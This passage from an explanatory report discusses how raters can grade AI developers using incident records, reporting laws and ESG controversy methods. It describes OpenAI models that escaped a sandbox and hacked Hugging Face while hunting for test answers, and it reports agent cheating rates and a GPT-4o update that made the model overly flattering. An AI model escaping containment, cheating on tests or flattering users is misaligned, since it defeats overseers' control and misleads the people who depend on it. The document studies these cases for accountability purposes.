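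Even the developer may not be sure what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the internal data, but could say only that several changes that looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the problem. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to the cause, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

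The relevant logs may also no longer exist by the time a rater learns of an incident from a lawsuit or news story. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing.

These records would explain the agent's behaviour better than they would explain the managers' decisions. Aviation investigators use a scheme with separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole. The three categories for AI agents have no equivalent, although a manager's decision may explain why a system factor was present. A rater judging a developer's conduct would therefore also want staff warnings, risk assessments and records of who approved a release.

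Ezell and colleagues conclude that developers have the best information but poor incentives to share it, and that governments could compel them to provide it. A rater has neither the information nor the power to compel its release, so for most incidents it will have to record what the developer knew as "unknown".

### What became public about the Hugging Face break-in

The databases do include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the kind of event that people who work on advanced AI worry about most.

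The Hugging Face break-in became known through the two companies involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, without knowing which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret, but without OpenAI's statement outsiders might have taken much longer to connect it to the company.

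The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* is unusually well documented, with 12 reports, three of them statements by the companies. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds details of an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Together, these sources give only a partial account of OpenAI's conduct.

| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the models do? | Both companies' accounts, and a technical reconstruction by outside researchers in September |
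| When did OpenAI first see signs of trouble? | It acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May |
| Had anyone warned it? | The New York Times reported that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months earlier and that the executives ignored them |
| Were its safeguards adequate? | The outside investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine this |
| Did it act properly on what it knew? | The investigators agreed not to examine this either, and looked only at 26 June to 13 July |

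The case supports both views. The incident exposed a failure of control that no published safety policy would have revealed, and it led journalists and researchers to look further. But the best evidence about OpenAI's conduct came from journalists, and the investigators' remit did not cover the questions that matter most for a rating.

A rater could also miss evidence that does exist. The AIID's description and editor's notes cover the events and their dates, but the story about the ignored warnings appears only among the attached reports. The summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) mentions harm only to Hugging Face, but later reports in the AIID also describe compromised accounts at other companies.

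Other developers may have had similar failures that nobody disclosed. In July, the public broadcaster KQED noted in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers did not mean they had none. Meta soon disclosed one, which the AI Incident Database lists as incident 1649.

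OpenAI's disclosures were also incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. A rater should therefore enter "no information" rather than a good score for a developer with no recorded incidents of this kind.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to these companies' filings, and the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). Of those, 27 were in current reports, which companies file when something significant happens, and 6 were in annual or quarterly reports.

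The low rate does not by itself show that companies are concealing incidents. One misleading image in Google Search may be serious for the person shown but too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. The filings also cover some kinds of harm far better than others. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that involved harms to society, such as disinformation.

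Filings can still help show what a company knew. If a company warned investors about a type of harm before an incident, it can hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen that harm. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, Alphabet before 44% and Meta before 41%.

A rater shouldn't treat those percentages as safety scores, because a company may mention a risk to protect itself from lawsuits without doing anything to reduce it. Almost half of the valid matches also rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Filings rarely show what a company learned, either. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of those cases and changed it without adding anything about that risk in another 44%.

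### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws could provide some of the missing information, since they don't depend on a journalist finding the story. The table covers California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and two articles of the EU AI Act.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
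| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents; for large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, but the state will publish a report from 2027 |
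| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | New York State | No duty to publish |

Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under Articles 55 and 73 of the EU AI Act go to different bodies, which don't have to combine them. They also note that the definition of "serious incident" excludes many harms most people would consider serious. The Act's original timetable applied Article 55 from August 2025 and Article 73 from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a rater should check the current dates before expecting reports under Article 73.

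EU incident reports could eventually be useful. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. The databases lack this information, but the reports would go to officials.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the events it covers:

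- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- deception by a model that evades its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In the report, they must state why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

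At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, this was because the harm was not severe enough and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant state assembly committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the break-in.

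A rater can't read the reports that companies do file. The text of the law, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts them from public records requests, though the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. CalMatters (2025) reports that even those copies may have passages removed to protect trade secrets. The exemption also covers summaries of internal-use risk assessments. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They would be the best regular source on internal deployment if anyone outside government could see them.

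California may widen its AI rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September that asked state agencies for recommendations on expanded incident reporting and mandatory independent checks. The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A recommendation doesn't oblige any company to report, so raters shouldn't expect new data until a rule takes effect.

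New York's law may cover more events without actual harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* describes a 2025 version of the bill that would have required developers to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That description predates the governor's signature, so a rater should check the final text before relying on it.

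Wei and Heim also list China and South Korea among the places that had adopted reporting rules for general-purpose AI by November 2025, although Mengesha's later list omits both. China's 2023 rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. The rules cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but the reports probably reveal more about the control of speech than about safety.

As of early December 2026, none of the four provisions in the table appears to have produced a public summary of incidents. A rater can still ask every company whether it has filed a report under any of these laws and whether it will share a redacted copy. An answer of "none filed" would mean only that the company thinks nothing met the legal threshold. On the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI could have given that answer after the Hugging Face break-in.

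### Courts, public investigations and threat reports

Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, so lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can see what managers knew. But many cases settle before a court rules on the facts, as the case against Character.AI and Google did. A rater can still use documents that became public before a settlement, as long as the entry separates what a document shows from what a lawyer claims it shows.

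Public investigations can provide more detail. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, transport authorities published detailed reports on the crash. Richards and her co-authors cite a 2022 study that used these reports to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational. They note that most incidents in the AIID have no such reports. A rater who finds one should give it far more weight than a dozen more news articles.

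Company threat reports, such as Anthropic's on the espionage campaign, are a poor basis for counting misuse, but they can show how a company finds abuse, how quickly it acts and whether it warns the victims. A rater can compare the reports on whether the company gives dates, explains how it found the abuse and admits failures.

### Standardised tests

Unlike incident reports, safety tests can produce failure rates, because the tester knows how many times each model attempted a task. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

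| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Press coverage and user numbers can't distort these rates. A rater can also check whether chance could explain a difference between them. If each model had 500 runs, for example, 0.8% would be 4 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.0%. The interval for 4.1% would be about 2.5% to 6.2%, so the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would probably be real. The intervals would be wider if runs of the same scenario tend to give the same result.

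Turning model results into a company result requires a further choice. Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight. A simple average gives Google 35.4%, but if Gemini 4 Neon handled 90% of the relevant use, the weighted figure would be 13.5%:

(0.9 × 8.0%) + (0.1 × 62.8%) = 13.5%

The same usage data that raters lack for incidents would therefore help here too. Without them, it is better to list each model separately.

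The tests measure behaviour in situations that Gray Swan designed. A low cheating rate is not evidence of how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager, and an agent may behave differently with a real customer's files. The tests can show that a model has a high rate of cheating, a tendency that could cause harm, but they don't show whether anyone has been harmed.

OpenAI's models were also cheating when they broke into Hugging Face, since they were looking for the answers to their test. Five months later, a newer OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in the table. OpenAI may well have improved its training in between. But one of the models in the break-in was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. A test of a released model can't show how its developer runs and monitors unreleased models.

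## Turning the checked records into part of a grade

Once a rater has checked the records, they have a list of incidents for each company, with evidence labels, severity scores and some estimate of exposure. They then have to decide how each list affects the company's grade. There are at least four ways to do this, and each is vulnerable to different mistakes from the earlier steps.

### Four designs

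The most mechanical way to grade a developer is with a numerical score. The rater weights each incident by severity, adds up the weights and divides by exposure. Anyone with the list of records can recompute the score and see how much it depends on each of the rater's choices. In a long list, isolated mistakes tend to cancel out, but biases against one company, such as heavier press coverage, do not.

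To set the weights, the rater must also compare very different harms. Aviva Investors (2021), a fund manager, interviewed Dan Neale of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on sustainable development. Neale said that nobody wants to declare that "300 cases of sexual harassment are equivalent to four fatalities", but that rankers need to make some comparison of this kind and should be open about it.

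A second design caps the grade after a confirmed severe incident. For example, a company might get no more than a C for current harms for two years after a court finds that its product caused a death. Duplicate records don't affect the grade, because ten records of one death trigger the same cap as one. But the grade can depend on a single judgement about severity or attribution.

A ceiling also puts large companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two products are equally safe, with one severe incident expected each year per billion users. A company with 100 million users has about a 10% chance of at least one severe incident in a year, while a company with a billion users has a 63% chance. And because the ceiling requires a confirmed incident, a company that denies everything and settles may never trigger it. It would be fairer to apply the ceiling only where the company's conduct also fell short,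 for instance because managers ignored a warning.

 

The Future of Life Institute uses a third design, in which experts judge a file of cases. Experts can consider details that don't fit a formula, such as the third-party rule pack in the Gemini case, and what a company did afterwards. Aviva Investors found that its own scoring system, which draws on past controversies, gave Boeing and Airbus similarly low scores. Yet Airbus had replaced its chief executive after a bribery scandal, while Boeing had largely kept its management after two fatal crashes.

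Any omission or mistake in a case file can affect every expert's grade, because they all read the same file. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent. Grading incidents separately, with a written reason for each case, would make the judgements easier to check. Where the facts are disputed, experts can grade the developer's response instead. Neale's organisation does this in its human rights benchmark, which assesses how a company responds to an allegation without ruling on whether the allegation is true.

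In the fourth design, an incident prompts the rater to check what companies claim, but doesn't itself count toward a grade. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July 2026, a rater could have asked every company how it keeps security tests off the live internet, then graded the answers and any supporting evidence. A duplicate report or a false allegation would waste some of the rater's time but wouldn't lower anyone's grade. Each check has to cover every company, because the rater might otherwise check only those in the news.

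| Design | Errors it absorbs | Errors it magnifies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Isolated mistakes in a long list | Duplicates, unequal press coverage, wrong exposure figures |
| Ceiling | Duplicates, missing minor incidents | A wrong severity or attribution in one serious case |
| Expert case file | Unusual cases that no rule covers | Omissions and mistakes in the file |
| Prompt for checks | Duplicates, disputed severity, false allegations | Unequal press coverage, if only companies in the news get checked |

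For most ratings of AI developers, using incident records to prompt checks is the safest default, because the grade then depends on evidence that the rater can seek from every company in the same way. A case file is a useful addition for severe incidents. A weighted score makes sense for a narrow type of harm with good exposure data, such as robotaxi crashes.

### How investment firms score controversies

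Firms that rate companies for investors on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues also turn news stories into scores, known as controversy ratings.

MSCI (2026), which sells ratings and indexes to investors, scores each case from 0 (worst) to 9. Its analysts first set the severity of a case by combining the nature of the harm with its scale. A death is "very serious", the highest level for the nature of harm, but if the case affected fewer than ten people, its scale is the lowest, so its severity is "moderate". The analysts raise the severity one level if the harm fell on an especially vulnerable group or the company tried to cover it up.

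The analysts then decide whether the company's role was direct or indirect. It is usually direct if the company's operations or products allegedly caused or contributed to the harm. It is usually indirect if the link is a business relationship, if third parties misused the product, or if an ongoing investigation leaves the role uncertain. An indirect role improves the score by one point. A case also scores better once the company has dealt with some or all of the complaints.

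Under these rules, the death of Adam Raine could get three different flags, depending on how an analyst judged OpenAI's role and Raine's vulnerability. The death would be a moderate case. It would score 4 and get a yellow flag if it were direct and ongoing, or score 5 and get a green flag if the analyst considered OpenAI's role uncertain. If the analyst considered a 16-year-old especially vulnerable, the case would become severe, and with a direct role it would score 1 and get an orange flag.

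MSCI gives each company the score of its worst case, which is a strict version of the ceiling design. A company with no cases gets a 10, the best possible score. MSCI doesn't check whether allegations are true. It may also close a case just because public criticism has stopped, after one year for moderate cases, two for severe ones and three for very severe ones. Press coverage therefore affects the score both by opening cases and by keeping them open, so a company benefits in both ways if its victims can't get a journalist's attention.

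Sustainalytics, a ratings firm owned by Morningstar, groups incidents on the same topic into an "event". According to its *Controversy Ratings Research FAQ For Companies* (2025), analysts give each event two ratings from 1 to 5 (worst), one for its impact and one for the business risk to the company, and use the worse of the two. Impact covers the scale and scope of the harm, the company's role and what it did to put things right. A safety rater could copy the impact rating and leave out business risk, which measures danger to shareholders.

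Sustainalytics holds a parent company responsible for subsidiaries it controls, though it may reduce the parent's share depending on how much control it has and the subsidiary's relative size. It treats every partner in a joint venture as having a controlling interest. MSCI usually considers a partner directly involved only if it owns at least 30% or is the main operator. Sustainalytics would therefore treat a partner with a 20% stake and no operating role as having a controlling interest, while MSCI would usually treat it as indirectly involved.

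Controversies can also lower a broader ESG score. At Sustainalytics, a category 3 event generally reduces the score for how well a company manages the issue by 25%, a category 4 event by 25–50%, and a category 5 event by at least 50%. *Predicting Companies' ESG Ratings from News Articles Using Multivariate Timeseries Analysis* (2022) describes a similar system at Refinitiv, a financial data company, where bad news lowers a score based mainly on companies' own reports. S&P Global assesses the impact of a case and the company's response separately, which the Future of Life Institute's incident indicator doesn't do.

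### How far these ratings disagree

Two well-established controversy ratings can give their worst scores to mostly different companies. In 2021, MSCI gave its worst score to 28 of 6,969 companies, and its competitor ISS gave its worst to 107 of 3,820. Aviva Investors found only seven companies on both lists, a quarter of MSCI's and about 7% of ISS's. Some of the difference may come from coverage, since MSCI rated many more companies. Aviva also has a commercial interest in arguing that investors need more than a score bought from a ratings provider, but the overlap is still small.

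The two firms also measure different things. ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research Methodology and Research Process* describes scores that reflect a company's involvement in controversies and its ability to identify, prevent and mitigate harm. MSCI considers what a company does about a particular case, but a company-wide policy doesn't change that case's status.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six firms and found that 56% of the disagreement came from measuring the same topic differently, 38% from covering different topics, and only 6% from weighting topics differently. These figures describe whole ESG ratings and don't isolate controversy scores, but they suggest that AI raters should worry at least as much about how they code each incident as about the weight they give it.

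*A joint model of correlated ordinal and continuous variables* (2024) found low correlations between company ratings from RepRisk, Refinitiv and Sustainalytics, and RepRisk's ratings were negatively correlated with the other two. If higher means better on all three scales, companies that did well with RepRisk tended to do worse with the others. One possible reason is that large companies publish more about their policies and also get more bad press, so they could score well on a rating that rewards disclosure and badly on one that counts scandals. The same could easily happen with AI companies.

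### A worked example

Alder and Birch are invented AI developers. Both run chatbots and supply models to other firms, but Alder is larger and gets more press. A search of the databases finds 60 records, 40 for Alder and 20 for Birch.

The rater counts harms that began in 2025 and that a database had recorded by 30 June 2026. Records often appear late. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, among incidents with a known harm date and record date, the record came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for a quarter of them. Some 2025 harms will therefore be missing from each company's count. The rater uses the same window in every calculation below, so any change in the ranking comes from the rule being tested.

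| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 40 | 20 |
| Records left after screening | 30 | 16 |
| Incidents after merging | 18 | 12 |
| Incidents after attribution | 12 | 6 |
| Severity points | 23 | 13 |
| Exposure, in billions of conversations | 40 | 25 |
| Severity points per billion conversations | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Grade for incidents | C | C |

Screening removes six hazards, four safety tests that harmed nobody, a theft of Alder's source code and three records outside the window. Merging affects Alder more, because seven records cover one lawsuit against it.

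The rater attributes incidents using the contribution rule, which leaves out six incidents for each company. The rater can rule out a contribution by Alder in three of its six and can't tell in the other three. For Birch, the rater can rule out a contribution in one and can't tell in five, because most of these incidents happened inside other firms' products.

The rater then scores each incident's severity on the four-level scale from earlier, where level 4 is a death. In this simplified example, each incident harmed one person or organisation.

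| Seriousness | Alder, counted | Alder, left out | Birch, counted | Birch, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With linear weights, the counted incidents give:

Alder: (5 × 1) + (4 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 23

Birch: (1 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 13

Both companies publish the number of conversations their models handle, including those in other firms' products, which real companies rarely do. Dividing each company's points by its number of conversations gives 0.58 points per billion conversations for Alder and 0.52 for Birch.

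The rater set the grade boundaries in advance: A below 0.25, B from 0.25, C from 0.5, D from 1 and F from 2. Both companies get a C. Alder looked twice as bad as Birch in the raw records, but after all the steps it is only about 11% worse. One fewer level 1 incident would give Birch 0.48 and a B.

### Testing the ranking

The rater now changes three choices, separately and together. The alternative attribution rule counts in full every incident involving the company's model. The alternative severity weights are the steep ones from earlier (1, 10, 100 and 1,000). The third change is to assume that Birch's harms are half as likely as Alder's to become public records, which doubles Birch's estimated rate. Halving the reporting probability for both companies would double both rates and leave the ranking unchanged.

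| Attribution | Severity weights | Birch's reporting probability | Alder | Birch | Worse company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model contributed | Linear | Same as Alder's | 0.58 | 0.52 | Alder |
| Every incident | Linear | Same as Alder's | 0.83 | 1.04 | Birch |
| Model contributed | Steep | Same as Alder's | 31.1 | 9.2 | Alder |
| Every incident | Steep | Same as Alder's | 34.2 | 54.1 | Birch |
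| Model contributed | Linear | Half of Alder's | 0.58 | 1.04 | Birch |
| Every incident | Linear | Half of Alder's | 0.83 | 2.08 | Birch |
| Model contributed | Steep | Half of Alder's | 31.1 | 18.5 | Alder |
| Every incident | Steep | Half of Alder's | 34.2 | 108.2 | Birch |

The first row is the original result. The ranking flips in five of the seven reruns. Changing either the attribution rule or the reporting probability alone is enough to flip it. Switching only to steep weights makes Alder look much worse, almost entirely because one death accounts for 1,000 of its 1,245 points.

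Five out of seven isn't a probability, because the reruns aren't equally likely and a rater could have picked different ones. The rater should choose the reruns before seeing the results, so that the results can't influence the choice.

Mengesha and colleagues' simulation method gives something closer to a probability. With the margins of error from their self-harm study, the original result gives a 53% chance that Alder is worse, a 40% chance that Birch is worse and a 7% chance of a tie, meaning a difference of less than about 5%. These figures don't account for the possibility that Birch's harms are less likely to be reported.

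The rater shouldn't rank Alder and Birch against each other. Under linear weights, Alder gets a C in every run, while Birch's grade ranges from C to F. The grade boundaries don't apply to the steep weights, which use a different scale. A fair published result would give Alder a C and Birch a range of C to F, and state that their order has not been established. If incidents made up 10% of the overall score, with 2 points for a C and 0 for an F, Birch's range would change its overall score by at most 0.2 points.

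The tests also show where more research would help. One of Birch's five unclear incidents is a death. If the rater found that Birch's model contributed to it, Birch would have 17 points and a rate of 0.68, worse than Alder's. An extra day researching that case would be more useful than a day refining the weights.

### Publishing the result

A rater should publish every record it considered, including the ones it dropped, with the reason for each decision. For each incident, it should include the evidence label, the companies' roles, the severity scores and the passages that support them. Readers who disagree with a rating can then find the exact decision they dispute. Allmendinger and colleagues provide a good model. Their codebook and data come with a browser tool that shows the labels for each incident.

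Companies should have a chance to correct facts before publication. When Sustainalytics is considering giving a company one of its two worst ratings, it emails the company, asks for comments that focus on factual errors and accepts only public documents. A rater of AI developers should send every company its full record list, whatever its likely grade, and give them all the same time to reply, such as two weeks. The rater should leave out the draft grade so that the discussion stays on the facts. It should also publish a log of any changes. A company that disagrees with a judgement can add a comment.

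A check like this could have caught several errors in the Future of Life Institute's incident sheet, such as the wrong date for the cyberattack on DeepSeek.

The rating also needs separate labels for "no incidents found" and "not enough evidence". The first means the rater found no incidents in sources that would probably have shown a serious one. The second means the sources couldn't show whether incidents had occurred, as with an open-weight model running on private computers. MSCI gives a 10 to any company without a case, which hides this difference.

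Finding no incidents is weak evidence that a company is safe. If each harm has a 5% chance of becoming a public record, a company that causes 58 harms still has about a 5% chance of having no records.

When there isn't enough evidence, the rater can show how much the missing indicator could matter. Suppose a rating has ten equally weighted indicators and a company averages 3.0 on the other nine. Its overall score would be 2.7 with an F for incidents and 3.1 with an A:

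(9 × 3.0 + 0) / 10 = 2.7

(9 × 3.0 + 4.0) / 10 = 3.1

The rater should publish that range and not fill the gap with an A. It should also report a range when a company's rank changes in the tests. A simple rule is to rank one company above another only if that order holds in every rerun chosen in advance, and otherwise to list them as tied.

### A checklist for readers

These questions can help a reader judge a published rating that uses incidents:

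1. Can you see every record, including the ones the rater dropped, and the reason for each decision?
2. Did the rater set the inclusion rules, time window and grade boundaries before looking at the companies' records?
3. Does each event count once, however many articles or database entries cover it?
4. Does the rating explain why an incident counts against the model developer when another firm's product was involved?
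5. Are allegations, admissions and official findings labelled separately?
6. Did at least two people score severity independently, and does the rating say how often they agreed?
7. Do the incidents and the exposure figure cover the same products and period?
8. Could a company have improved its score by disclosing less?
9. Is "not enough evidence" separate from "no incidents found", and does neither earn top marks automatically?
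10. Did every company have a chance to correct the facts?
11. Does the ranking hold under other reasonable rules, and if not, does the rating give a range?
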